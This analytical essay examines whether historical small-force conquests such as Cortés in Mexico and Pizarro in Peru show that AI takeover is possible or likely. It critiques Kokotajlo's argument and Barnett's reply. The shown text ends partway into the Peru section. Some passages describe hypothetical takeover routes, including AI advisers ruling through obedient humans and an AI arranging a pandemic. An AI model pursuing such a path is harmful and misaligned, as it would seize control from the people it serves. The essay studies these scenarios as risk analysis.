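# Conquest precedents and AI takeover: what they show is possible and what they say about likelihood

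## The argument from conquest and its two readings

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over human societies against their will, in a way people can no longer reverse. Researchers disagree about whether it could happen, what abilities an AI system would need, and how probable it is. Because no such event has occurred, some writers have turned to what they consider the closest historical parallel, small-force conquest, in which a state or empire is overthrown by a force that was a tiny fraction of its size when the campaign began. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec Empire, which had ruled several million people, had fallen. These writers argue that an AI system only somewhat more capable than its opponents might overthrow modern societies in a similar way.

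Daniel Kokotajlo's short essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) sets out the argument. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He warned at the start that he was not a historian and had not looked into the cases in detail, and that one set of case studies "doesn't prove anything about AI, even if it is suggestive". He has since become a prominent AI forecaster. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him, he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and then started the AI Futures Project. That group's scenario *AI 2027*, which ends in AI takeover by 2030, drew about a million visitors in its first few weeks.

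### Three conquerors and four handicaps

Cortés began with 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. On the way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he gathered local allies, who fought for or served the Spanish for their own reasons. By the final assault in May 1521 he had, in Kokotajlo's summary, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He seized the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him and then through puppet emperors, though Spanish dominance was not complete until 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had around a thousand European soldiers. In 1506 he helped his king plan to capture the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, and by 1513 he had carried out the plan. Some of his enemies had more cannon and gunpowder than he did,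 and neither plague nor civil war helped him. He did not, however, try to conquer the empires behind the ports.

Kokotajlo lists four handicaps that these men overcame, and he draws a lesson about AI from each.

The conquistadors had a minuscule share of the world's resources. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. Spain and Portugal sent some reinforcements, but neither came close to using its full strength, so the cases look more like private groups defeating states than like wars between states. Kokotajlo qualifies this slightly by adding that Cortés and Pizarro may have won their first audiences because they claimed to represent a great power. Much of their success was diplomatic, and he suggests that an AI takeover might be too. In that scenario, people would fight other people, the side with AI advisers would win, and the advisers would end up as the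 real rulers, using obedient humans to put down the rest.

The conquerors' edge in technology and cunning was modest. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still die and gunpowder ran short. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country far better than any Spaniard. He therefore treats equipment as only part of the explanation. His "non-expert guess" is that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practice. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. By analogy, an AI takeover might not require self-replicating nanobots or a machine that can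 talk anyone into anything. Better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, intelligence analysis and propaganda might be enough. However, no AI system will have practised taking over a world, and the cases do not support Kokotajlo's supposition that greater intelligence would substitute for experience.

The conquistadors also knew little about the places they attacked. Cortés sailed less than thirty years after Columbus's first voyage, on rumours of a rich empire, and learned its politics as he went. Kokotajlo expects a superhuman AI to be good at learning, and therefore dangerous even if it started out knowing little more than a few general facts about its makers.

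Finally, the Europeans were disunited. Cortés was defying his superiors and had to defeat the force sent to arrest him. The conquerors of Peru fought a civil war among themselves. Afonso took Malacca, a trading city in Southeast Asia, against the orders of a Portuguese rival. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Europeans off against each other, and answers that cunning explains part of it, "but mostly other things", which he does not name. He still concludes that competing AIs "should be able to conquer the world just fine". This claim goes well beyond what the cases support, since nobody can say whether those unnamed things would hold for AI systems.

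Overall, he draws the more careful conclusion that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly under these handicaps, so a takeover by a small AI "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think.

### The rule the essay set out to break

Soon after publication, he explained that he was answering people he had heard say that an entity must have more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. He named Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as examples, though the wording is his summary of what he had heard. On this view, an AI could take over by starting with the resources of a major country or by growing in power much faster than everybody else for a while. Such growth might come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems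 at an accelerating pace. But the people who held this view expected any such explosion to be spread over many places at once, which would leave no single AI far enough ahead.

Kokotajlo later called a related argument "the China argument". According to this argument, China is vastly more capable than the most capable human but cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be more capable than China before anyone needed to worry. He thinks this rests on a mistaken picture of conquest, in which the side with more total strength wins.

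"No force can overthrow a society much stronger than itself" is a universal statement, so one exception makes it false, however rare the exception and however odd its circumstances. Such an exception is an existence proof, a single real case showing that something is possible. A fruiting lemon tree in a cold town proves that lemons can grow there, and Cortés proves that a small force can conquer a much stronger society. This holds even if he was lucky or a hundred other expeditions failed.

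How far Cortés's success refutes the rule depends on the rule's exact wording. He conquered an empire, not the world, so his success does not directly contradict a claim about the whole world. It does contradict the general principle that makes the claim appealing, that a conqueror must outweigh the conquered. A defender of the rule can also point to the final assault on Tenochtitlan, where Kokotajlo puts the Aztec force at between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. By then Cortés and his allies were fighting at closer to even odds. Perhaps a conqueror does need superior force before the end. But the case shows that he can recruit most of it from the society he is attacking, and need not have it at the start or build it through faster growth. This is enough to refute the China argument as stated, which compares only what each side has at the beginning.

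One example shows that something can happen, but not how often it does. If a neighbour's lemon tree has survived, it could be the only survivor of two trees or of two thousand, and we would have to count the dead trees to find out. Similarly, attempts at conquest like the one that brought down the Aztec Empire might usually succeed or nearly always fail, and the empire's fall is consistent with either.

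Kokotajlo does try to go further. He rejects the charge of cherry-picking, arguing that three enormous successes from one small region within a few decades cannot be a coincidence, and he asserts that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". He also reports that he had never heard of Afonso on the morning he began writing. He needed a third example, predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that similar stories must have happened around the same time, and found one. His successful prediction suggests that a common cause was at work in Iberian expansion. But because he was looking for successful conquests, he was unlikely to find the expeditions that failed, and a success rate has to include those.

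### What Barnett granted and what he denied

The most useful reply came from Matthew Barnett, who was summarising the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research. From reading historians, he had come to think that the American empires fell mainly because of Old World diseases, especially smallpox, and that European technology and strategy mattered relatively little. In the exchange that followed, he distinguished two readings of Kokotajlo's essay. He agreed completely that small groups with slight advantages can take over large areas, but disagreed that slight advantages are often sufficient by themselves, and he worried that readers would come away believing the second claim.

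The disagreement depends on the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition is one without which the outcome does not occur. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run, but it is not sufficient, since a car with a full tank and a flat battery will not start. A sufficient condition brings about the outcome by itself, as cutting off all of a candle's air puts it out. On Barnett's account, the Spanish edge may have been necessary for conquest but not sufficient.

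An enabling condition is a circumstance outside the conqueror's own ability that helped the conquest succeed, such as an epidemic or a civil war. Recurrence is the question of whether an enabling condition of a past case would also be present in the case one wants to predict. Barnett's main complaint was about recurrence. He argued that one cannot use the Spanish victories to predict anything about AI without getting their causes right, because one would not know which features of 1521 have to recur. If the cause was disease, the natural lesson would concern AI systems that create pandemics, a danger he thought deserved separate study.

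His distinction also exposes a gap in the essay. Kokotajlo argues that if he is wrong about the conquerors' superior cunning, then "the conclusion is even stronger", because they won with an even smaller advantage. This follows only if nothing outside their control made up the difference. If an epidemic accounts for the part of the victory that he credits to cunning, his conclusion becomes weaker, because an AI would then need an epidemic or some equivalent.

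Three claims are in play by this point, and they need different evidence:

- A small force can overthrow a much larger society. One genuine case establishes this, and Barnett and Kokotajlo both accept it.
- A modest edge in technology and cunning is often sufficient by itself. To support this one would need to look at many attempts by forces with such an edge, failures included, and check how they fared where no epidemic or civil war came to their aid.
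- An AI system that attempted a takeover would probably succeed. Even a long run of victories by human adventurers would not establish this. One would also have to show that the AI had a comparable edge, and that modern societies were vulnerable in the ways that mattered in the earlier cases.

The essay can be read as defending only the claim that AI takeover is possible, by removing an objection to it, or as offering evidence about how likely takeover is. The published conclusion, which says "occasionally possible", fits the first reading, but Kokotajlo did not always keep to it. In the exchange with Barnett, he restated his original point as the claim that a small group can sometimes "reliably" take over a large region, which does not clearly fit either reading. He also said he was now fairly convinced that an AI generally more intelligent than people could take over the world without being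 superintelligent, reasoning that the conquistadors had surely differed less from their victims than such an AI would differ from us.

### The caveat that came and went

Barnett and others raised disease, and Kokotajlo amended the essay in response. He added "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to the statement that small forces can occasionally conquer large regions. He did not think this conceded much. Afonso had succeeded without help from disease, and Kokotajlo believed the American empires would have remained far stronger than the Spaniards even after a very large loss of population, although Barnett disputed how much strength such a loss leaves behind. Kokotajlo thought the important factor was that the invaders could find local factions willing to join them against the ruling power. Ordinary civil wars, rebellions and great-power wars produce such factions quite often.

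Barnett answered that the amended claim was close to trivial, since an organised group can of course take control of a society in complete disarray. The interesting question was now whether AI would arrive in a world in that condition, which he thought far from obvious. If it did, one should study whatever had caused the disarray. Kokotajlo conceded that the exchange had made him less confident and that somebody ought to read the history properly. He also remarked that an AI might arrange a pandemic itself. An enabling condition would then become part of the attacker's plan, and recurrence would depend much more on what the AI could do than on the state of the world it found.

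Kokotajlo did the reading himself, and wrote down predictions beforehand to guard against fitting the facts to his thesis. He then added a note to the essay saying that he had read "three giant history books" and was taking back the caveat, and that "My original claims were correct." The note doesn't name the books or give the evidence that changed his mind, so his verdict settles little about disease. The essay also repeats the caveat further down the page, without retracting it there. Withdrawing the caveat changes less than it seems to, because the original conclusion already required "mildly favorable circumstances", a vaguer and weaker condition than chaos and disruption.

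In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that it had held up very well against the books and that the criticism about disease seemed to have been "pretty wrong". He thought the matter important because people he respected, including staff at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, seemed to him to believe that an AI would need godlike powers to take over, and the conquistadors were his favourite counterexample. To illustrate that belief, he cited a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance of takeover even if a misaligned AI had escaped, sought power and caused at least a trillion dollars of damage.

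Anyone who cites the conquests to argue that 40% is too low is using them as evidence of likelihood. The existence proof is somewhat relevant to that figure, because people who gave a low estimate on the grounds that a challenger must be stronger than everyone else combined now have to give up that reason. But people can doubt that an escaped AI would win for other reasons, such as its dependence on hardware that people control, and the fall of Tenochtitlan doesn't address those doubts.

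## The conquest of Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés left Cuba in 1519 with a licence to explore the mainland coast and bring back captives, whom the colonists wanted as labourers because most of the islands' own people had died. He had no authority to conquer or settle. Diego Velásquez, the governor who had sponsored the voyage, came to distrust his ambition and decided to withdraw support, but Cortés sailed before Velásquez could remove him. A year later Velásquez sent an army to arrest Cortés, but it ended up supplying him with new soldiers and introducing smallpox to Mexico.

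### From the coast to the capital

Cortés landed on the Mexican coast on 21 April 1519. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, lists 450 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* puts the number of men at 600, and Kokotajlo's essay at 500. Matthew Restall, a historian of the Spanish conquests, adds 200 native Cubans whom Cortés brought with him. Cortés had no allies on the mainland yet.

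Hernán Cortés founded a settlement at Veracruz, had himself named its military commander, and destroyed his ships so that nobody could desert. Within weeks he had interpreters, including an enslaved young woman called Malintzin, and through them he learned how many people resented Aztec rule. The Mexica of Tenochtitlan led the empire under Moctezuma II. They collected tribute from conquered peoples and took captives from their neighbours for labour and sacrifice.

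Tlaxcala, a highland state and an old enemy of the Mexica, became Cortés's most important partner. According to McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, a study of sixteenth-century sources, the Tlaxcalan lord Maxixcatzin was the first highland ruler to side with him. In October 1519 Spaniards and Tlaxcalans occupied the city of Cholula and massacred many thousands of its inhabitants, after which other kingdoms also made alliances. In November Cortés marched on Tenochtitlan with a few hundred Spaniards and about 6,000 native warriors. Kokotajlo's essay mentions allies gained on the road but introduces the alliance with Tlaxcala only after the Spaniards fled the capital in 1520. Because the alliance began earlier, Cortés never faced Tenochtitlan with his 500 men alone.

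Moctezuma let Cortés's force into the island city, which held more than 200,000 people. Spanish victories had apparently impressed him deeply. Sources written after the conquest claim that he took Cortés for a returning god, but nobody can verify this. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and began giving orders through him.

### Narváez and the expulsion

In April 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed near Veracruz with the force Velásquez had sent, which was about twice as large as Cortés's. Cortés left 200 men to guard Moctezuma, marched to the coast with the rest, surprised Narváez and took the survivors into his army. By those figures, he may have led back more than twice as many Spaniards as he had first brought to Mexico.

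While Cortés was away, his garrison massacred a group of nobles at a festival and the city rose against it. When he returned, the Mexica trapped his whole army in the palace. Moctezuma died in the fighting, killed by the Spanish according to Kokotajlo. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans fought their way out, and the forces of Moctezuma's brother Cuitlahuac nearly annihilated them.

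The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. Cuitlahuac, now ruler, tried to rally the native kingdoms against the invaders, and the Tlaxcalans had to decide whether to keep sheltering a beaten army. McCaa credits Maxixcatzin with persuading them to stay loyal. If he had failed, the campaign would very probably have ended that summer.

### Smallpox

Narváez's expedition carried smallpox from Cuba. The earliest witness, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a judge who sailed with the fleet, reported to the emperor Charles V in August 1520 that native Cubans in the party had passed it to the people of the coast. Later chronicles attribute its arrival to an enslaved African. Historians agree that it arrived in April or May 1520. It moved slowly inland, reached Tlaxcala by about September and Tenochtitlan in September or October, and lasted some sixty days in the capital. The native accounts that McCaa collected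 put the outbreak in the months before Cortés returned, though one textbook, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, places it in 1521.

Smallpox killed people on both sides. Cuitlahuac died of it in late November or early December, after a reign of eighty days, and so did several lords of Chalco, a city in the same valley. Tlaxcala lost Maxixcatzin, though only once his people's loyalty was secure, and many others. The Spaniards largely escaped, since almost everyone in Spain caught smallpox as a child. In Mexico it struck adults and children at once, which left nobody to fetch water or make food, and the Nahua elders who later described the epidemic remembered that many victims starved.

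Nursing greatly improves survival. McCaa cites an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99 in which 24 of the 421 patients who accepted care died, about 6%, compared with 74% in a settlement that refused it. The Spaniards knew from experience at home that nursing helped. Nobody knows whether they nursed their Tlaxcalan allies, but they did not nurse anyone in Tenochtitlan.

Estimates of the smallpox toll differ widely. The historian Francis Brooks argued that the outbreak was mild and that the story of mass death was a Franciscan myth. McCaa rechecked Brooks's sources, concluded that Brooks had misread several of them, and estimated that between a tenth and a half of the population died, perhaps near the middle of that range. One conquistador, Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, testified in the 1540s that more than a quarter of the native people had died, including many warriors and captains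 whom the Spaniards would otherwise have had to fight. He was claiming a reward for his part in the siege, so he had little to gain by crediting the disease. But the Franciscan friar Motolinía wrote that smallpox killed mainly the poor and children, while the siege killed the lords. If he was right, the epidemic killed fewer Mexica soldiers than the overall toll suggests. The native annals name many rulers among the dead, but this is weak evidence against him because annals routinely name rulers.

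The political effects are easier to trace. A new Mexica ruler normally raided subject towns soon after taking power, to make them acknowledge him. Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time for this, and Cortés won over the subject towns one at a time, often by negotiation. Native lordships had also fallen vacant, and Cortés reported that local leaders asked him to name the successors. Cortés had a motive to exaggerate, because he was defending his use of a royal power, but Bernal Díaz, a soldier in his army, was in Tlaxcala when the appointments were made. Virginia Tech's *Demographic Catastrophe*, a teaching module, notes that Díaz wrote his chronicle in the 1560s to correct a flattering biography of Cortés. Díaz also recalled that the army re-entered the city of Texcoco unopposed in January 1521, partly because many warriors were still too weak to fight.

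In his exchange with Barnett, Kokotajlo argued that people treated Cortés much the same before and after the epidemic. He was right that they allied with him and underestimated him from the start. But as far as the sources show, no one asked him to choose their kings until the epidemic struck.

### The brigantines and the siege

During the epidemic the Spaniards recovered in Tlaxcala and received reinforcements. They also began building brigantines, small sailing warships for the lake around Tenochtitlan, under a shipbuilder who happened to be in the company. By May 1521 Cortés had 13 brigantines, 16 cannon and about 1,000 Spaniards. Estimates of his native warriors range from Macmillan's 75,000 to Kokotajlo's 200,000, so Spaniards made up between 0.5% and 1.3% of the army. The defenders had 400 boats and, on Kokotajlo's figures, a force of similar size. Some city-states had stayed loyal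 to them, others tried to stay out of the war, and a few joined Cortés and then left him.

Tenochtitlan fell in late summer 1521 after a hard fight. The Spaniards then broke their treaties and asserted their rule over their allies as well.

### Did Cortés govern Mexico before the epidemic?

After further reading, Kokotajlo made his main argument against the importance of disease, which is that Cortés "actually ruled all Mexico for several months before the disease arrived" and that the later fighting was a rebellion against that rule. If this is correct, the essential conquest took place without smallpox.

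Cortés entered the capital in November 1519. The epidemic arrived with Narváez's expedition, which did not land until April 1520. The epidemic therefore played no part in the march inland, the Tlaxcalan alliance or the kidnapping of Moctezuma.

But "ruled all Mexico" overstates Cortés's power. His authority depended on one captive, whose own influence, in Macmillan's account, crumbled once Cortés had seized him. Tlaxcala was an ally with interests of its own. Within weeks of the festival massacre, the Mexica had a new leader and had driven out the entire Spanish army, which was by then much larger than the one they had admitted. Kokotajlo replies that the Spaniards provoked the rising themselves, and that with better luck it might not have happened or might have failed. That is possible, but Spanish control was still weak if one serious mistake by the garrison could end it.

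McCaa describes Cortés's letters to Charles V as briefs written to advance his case. Cortés had disobeyed his orders, so he stood to gain by presenting Mexico as a province that already belonged to the king and had then rebelled. He probably had real influence over the capital's government that winter through a hostage, without ever controlling the empire.

The same dates are also a problem for Kokotajlo's argument. Smallpox had not reached Tenochtitlan when the Mexica drove the Spaniards out. Cortés had pulled off one remarkable coup and suffered one disastrous defeat before the disease took hold there, and he won his lasting victory afterwards.

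### Weapons, disease and a war among neighbours

Historians have explained that victory by Spanish weapons, by smallpox, and by the wars that Mesoamerican states were already fighting with one another.

The case for weapons is stronger than Kokotajlo presents in his essay. A reader sent him the view of a military historian who considered American armies thousands of years behind those of Old World farming societies. In the historian's view, any one of horses, steel or disciplined close formations would probably have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage. Most of these were ancient, and a Roman legion that crossed the ocean would have had many of the same advantages. Kokotajlo's own reading partly supports this. The Mexica had no experience of fighting at night, did not foresee that cavalry would ride down their commanders, and never mastered the pike, which he thought was their best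 hope against horses. Their obsidian-edged swords cut flesh but did little against mail. If the military historian is right, Mexico is a poor example of what a *slightly* superior force can do, because the Spanish advantage was large.

Even so, weapons were not enough. In June 1520 Cortés had the same steel and horses, more Spaniards than ever before and several thousand allies, and he lost. Eleven months later he came back with about 1,000 Spaniards and eventually won. By then he was attacking from outside the city instead of fighting his way out, he had ships on the lake, his allies had grown from thousands to many tens of thousands, and the Mexica had been through an epidemic and lost two rulers. Because these changes came together, comparing the two battles cannot show how much each contributed.

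Barnett's argument about disease drew on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which argues that Europeans had acquired immunity to Old World diseases that Native Americans lacked. McCaa accepts that the disease was catastrophic but finds no proof of inherited immunity. He puts more weight on the lack of earlier exposure, which made adults as vulnerable as children and left the sick with no one to care for them. Several textbooks combine disease with other factors, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the epidemic the same weight as military resources and strategy.

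Recent historians reject the usual question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight books on the conquests, calls it misleading. In the best known of these books, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall denies that a few great men won the Americas for the crown. He argues that the conquistadors were free agents, that many of those who fought alongside them were Black Africans and many more were Indigenous, and that the conquest remained incomplete throughout the sixteenth century. He also rejects explanations that assume European societies were superior. In the 2021 edition he regrets his phrase "native allies" because many local rulers had started the alliances themselves. Stefan Rinke, in another of the books, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as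 the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war, in which Tlaxcalans and others found the Spaniards useful and so joined them.

This account fits the numbers better than the traditional one, since about 99% of the besiegers were Mesoamerican. But it does not explain why Tlaxcala, already an enemy of the Mexica, had not brought the empire down before Cortés arrived, or why the Spaniards ended up ruling everybody else after the coalition won. Rinke notes that life improved for some Nahuatl-speaking peoples after the war, if only briefly. A reader who shared Restall's outlook told Kokotajlo that the Spaniards had not really conquered Mexico, since most people there came under effective control only much later. Kokotajlo answered that what matters is when the conquered lose any realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. That is the right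 test for a comparison with AI takeover, which by definition people can no longer reverse, although the sources do not establish when the peoples of Mexico lost that chance.

The explanations also overlap more than the dispute suggests. A military history that McCaa quotes described the victory as "more political than military" and attributed it to the deaths of two kings and to the tens of thousands of native troops who joined Cortés. The first king, Moctezuma, died as a Spanish captive, and the second died of smallpox.

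### The predictions Kokotajlo registered

Kokotajlo made predictions before his reading, gave confidence levels for most of them, and graded them afterwards. His grades for the predictions about Mexico are below.

| Prediction | Confidence | His own grade |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes, though the book gave no figures |
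| He would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease | 80% | Yes |
| He would find written evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Between ambiguous and no |
| Cortés had much more relevant information than the Aztec leaders | 90% | Probably true, but less so than he had thought |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
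| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Guns mattered little | None given | True of handguns; cannon were useful, mostly against fortifications |
| In order of importance: armour, horses, steel weapons, guns | 20% | No; horses came first, and perhaps ships should rank high |

He made a similar list for Peru. He gave a 70% chance that he would conclude disease had mattered mainly by reducing the number of native troops and starting a civil war, and he graded this prediction as correct.

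The prediction about winning without disease matters most for the argument with Barnett. Kokotajlo wrote that the chance was "definitely" above 10% and possibly above 50%. He reasoned that Cortés had held power before the epidemic, that the rising might never have happened, that Tlaxcala had also lost people and leaders, and that Cuauhtémoc seemed as able as Cuitlahuac, the ruler he replaced. The last two points treat the epidemic as a loss that fell about equally on both sides, but equal losses may have affected the two sides differently. The death of a Tlaxcalan lord could let Cortés appoint a successor, whereas Cuitlahuac's death left the Mexica with an untried ruler just as their subjects were deciding whom to follow.

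Publishing the predictions was good practice, and the grades include several misses, but they carry limited weight. A reader warned him at the start that the criteria were vague, and some would have been hard to fail. A factor of ten, for example, covers anything from ten allies killed per enemy to ten enemies killed per ally. The central prediction was about what he would eventually conclude, and he graded it himself.

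Kokotajlo's choice of book is a more serious problem. He used William Prescott's history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, published in the 1840s. Dyck describes the tradition that followed Prescott as one in which strong, brave and resourceful European men drive the action and Indigenous people play secondary roles. Such a history is a slanted source on whether Spanish cunning decided the war. It was also badly out of date on disease. Several of McCaa's sources were published only after Prescott wrote: the judge's report in 1866, Motolinía's own account in 1903 and the fuller version of Díaz in 1904. Alfred Crosby, whose work did much to establish the role of epidemics, first published on the subject in 1967. Kokotajlo later read other histories and did not change his mind, but the published grades are based on Prescott's.

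Even if we accept his figure, a conqueror with a little over a 10% chance of success would fail nearly nine times in ten. Those odds would support the claim that small forces can sometimes win without an epidemic, but not the claim that a modest advantage is often enough. The second claim would need a figure nearer the top of Kokotajlo's range, and he says only that the chance could be that high.

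### What the case proves possible

A party of about 500 foreigners, which grew to about 1,000, entered a region of rival states. In a little over two years, they assembled a coalition many times their own size, destroyed the dominant power and went on to rule their partners. The case proves that this can happen, but not that 500 men could have beaten the empire by themselves, because they never tried. It also doesn't prove that the coalition would have won without an epidemic, because smallpox came before the final siege.

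Local allies seem to have been necessary. They supplied nearly all the besiegers, and without Tlaxcala the Spanish army would not have survived to begin the siege. Some military advantage was probably necessary as well, since it gave the Tlaxcalans a reason to ally with a few hundred strangers. Kokotajlo suspects that the brigantines were also indispensable, because Tenochtitlan stood in a lake and the defenders had hundreds of boats. Outside reinforcements may also have been necessary, given how many men Cortés lost in June 1520.

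Kidnapping the emperor, Moctezuma, did not win Cortés the war. It gave him influence for a winter but ended in a rout, and he won the war after Moctezuma was dead. Smallpox clearly improved his chances. It killed the ruler who had beaten him, weakened the warriors who might have stopped his return, and left lordships vacant for him to fill. The Mexican evidence permits a wide range of answers on whether he would have lost without it, including Kokotajlo's and Barnett's.

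## The conquest of Peru, 1532–1572

The Inca Empire was the largest state in the Americas when Francisco Pizarro invaded it in 1532 with 168 men. It had a population of 10 million, according to *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)*, World History Encyclopedia's introduction to an interview with the writer of a popular history. Pizarro arrived at the end of a war between two claimants to the throne, and probably after an epidemic. Peru is therefore the best case for testing how much a small force's success depends on the condition of the society it attacks.

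The empire was well organised but young. According to Macmillan, it had eighty provinces in four regions, and its officials sent orders along a large network of roads and kept records on khipus, which were knotted, coloured cords. In 1438 the Incas had ruled only a kingdom around their capital, Cuzco. They had conquered many of their subjects, some only about sixty years before the Spaniards came.

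### A throne without an heir

The emperor Huayna Capac spent his last years conquering the north, around Quito, and died there of a disease some time between 1524 and 1528. The fullest survey of the evidence is Cook's (1999) history of epidemics in the sixteenth-century Andes, *El impacto de las enfermedades en el mundo andino del siglo XVI*. Cook discusses the chronicler Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa, who interviewed keepers of the khipus and described the deathbed. In his account, the nobles asked who should succeed, and the emperor named his son Ninan Cuyochi, or another son, Huascar, if the omens for Ninan Cuyochi were bad. A priest sacrificed an animal of the llama family, read the veins in its lungs and found the omens bad for both. When the nobles went back to ask for another name, Huayna Capac was dead. The priest then chose Ninan Cuyochi anyway, but Ninan Cuyochi had also died in the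 epidemic.

Huascar took power in Cuzco, and his half-brother Atahualpa fought him for the empire. Macmillan states that the war lasted five years and that Atahualpa won it on 13 May 1532, the day Pizarro landed on the northern coast. Provinces that the Incas had conquered were also rebelling.

Two deaths in one family were enough to start this crisis. The Incas had no fixed order of succession, so the empire could have split even if the disease had killed few other people. The causes of the fighting among Andeans are therefore partly a separate question from how many of them died.

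### Did smallpox kill Huayna Capac?

In the usual account, smallpox spread ahead of the Spaniards from their settlements in Panama or the Caribbean and killed both the emperor and his heir. Cook thinks this is probably right. His earliest witnesses are khipu keepers who told a Spanish governor in the early 1540s that Huayna Capac had died in a "pestilence of smallpox". About ten years later Juan de Betanzos, a soldier who had married an Inca princess, wrote that the emperor lost his reason, broke out in "mange and leprosy" and died within four days. Cook thinks these words were a translator's attempt to describe smallpox. Another soldier, Pedro de Cieza de León, called the disease smallpox and reported more than 200,000 deaths.

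Other chroniclers disagreed. Sarmiento wrote that the emperor died of fevers, "though others say" of smallpox and measles. One Andean historian named measles as the cause, and Garcilaso de la Vega, the son of an Inca noblewoman and a conquistador, wrote that the emperor caught a chill after bathing in a lake. Cook finds this account unconvincing and suspects Garcilaso thought smallpox too ugly a death for a glorious monarch.

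Robert McCaa, whose work supports the view that Mexico had a severe smallpox epidemic, doubts that a comparable case can be made for Peru. McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, call the documentary evidence for smallpox in Peru before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". A broad range of sources documents the first outbreak in Mexico and the death of Cuitlahuac, whereas the case for Peru rests almost entirely on brief references in chronicles, few of which state unequivocally that Huayna Capac died of smallpox.

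*The Great Andean Epidemic of 1524-5*, a draft paper by Kiracofe and Marr (2002), proposes a different disease, bartonellosis. Sand flies transmit this bacterial infection, which is native to the Andes and causes fever followed by a severe skin eruption. It has broken out in armies on the march and among labourers on public works, and an outbreak in 1871 killed 8,000 railway workers near Lima. Kiracofe and Marr point out that nobody who saw Huayna Capac's illness left an account of it, and that a single Quechua term, *muru oncoy*, covered both smallpox and measles. The Spaniards also misdiagnosed a disease that killed as many as 60 members of Pizarro's expedition on the coast of Ecuador in 1531. One Spanish writer called it a kind of smallpox, although an eyewitness had described warts full of blood, which suggest bartonellosis.

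Kiracofe and Marr also trace how modern historians became so confident that the disease was smallpox. In 1913 the Peruvian scholar José Toribio Polo called smallpox probable. Juan Lastres leaned towards smallpox in 1951 but thought it could also have been typhus. Henry Dobyns in 1963 and Cook in 1981 then presented smallpox as fact, citing these more cautious writers and, according to Kiracofe and Marr, adding no new evidence. In 1999 Cook wrote that it was "probably" smallpox, which is closer to what the sources support.

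Neither diagnosis fits every report. Sarmiento and another chronicler, Miguel Cabello de Balboa, wrote that the epidemic was already killing the emperor's relatives in Cuzco before he fell ill some 1,500 kilometres to the north. If smallpox came from Panama, it should have reached the north first. Cook mentions a suggestion that it came instead from Ferdinand Magellan's stop at the River Plate in 1520. But he also notes that the two accounts are so alike that one chronicler may have copied the other, or both may have copied a lost original, so they may amount to a single source. Bartonellosis is a native disease and ought to have been familiar, but Pedro Pizarro, who took part in the conquest and finished his history around 1571, wrote that the people had never seen this disease before.

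In July 2026 geneticists published the first smallpox DNA from the Inca lands. They tested bones from 13 people at a cemetery in northern Chile and found the virus in two, a young man and a woman in her early thirties, according to *Telltale DNA*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The strain had split from a European branch of the virus around 1296. The burials date from between the late fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries, according to *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas*, an announcement by Trinity College Dublin, the lead scientist's university. The findings confirm that Europeans brought smallpox to the region, but not that it arrived before Pizarro. CIDRAP still describes the evidence about Huayna Capac as inconclusive.

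The diagnosis matters because it affects how lucky Pizarro was. If the emperor died of a European disease, the Spanish presence in the Americas had helped to cause the civil war, and other invaders of empires with no previous exposure to their diseases could expect to find similar disorder. If he died of a local disease, Pizarro's arrival during the civil war was a coincidence, and we have less reason to expect other invaders to be so fortunate. Smallpox remains the best guess, but no eyewitness account of the illness survives.

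### Cajamarca

Atahualpa was on his way to Cuzco for his coronation when he sent envoys to invite the Spaniards to meet him at Cajamarca, a provincial town in the mountains. He had an army of about 40,000 nearby, or about 240 men for every Spaniard.

Kokotajlo writes that Pizarro got to the emperor by promising that he came in peace and would bring gifts and useful information. Atahualpa seems less gullible in Macmillan's account, where he was setting a trap of his own. He meant to seize the horses and the ablest of the strangers for his army and execute the rest, but he wrongly assumed that so few men would not dare to attack first.

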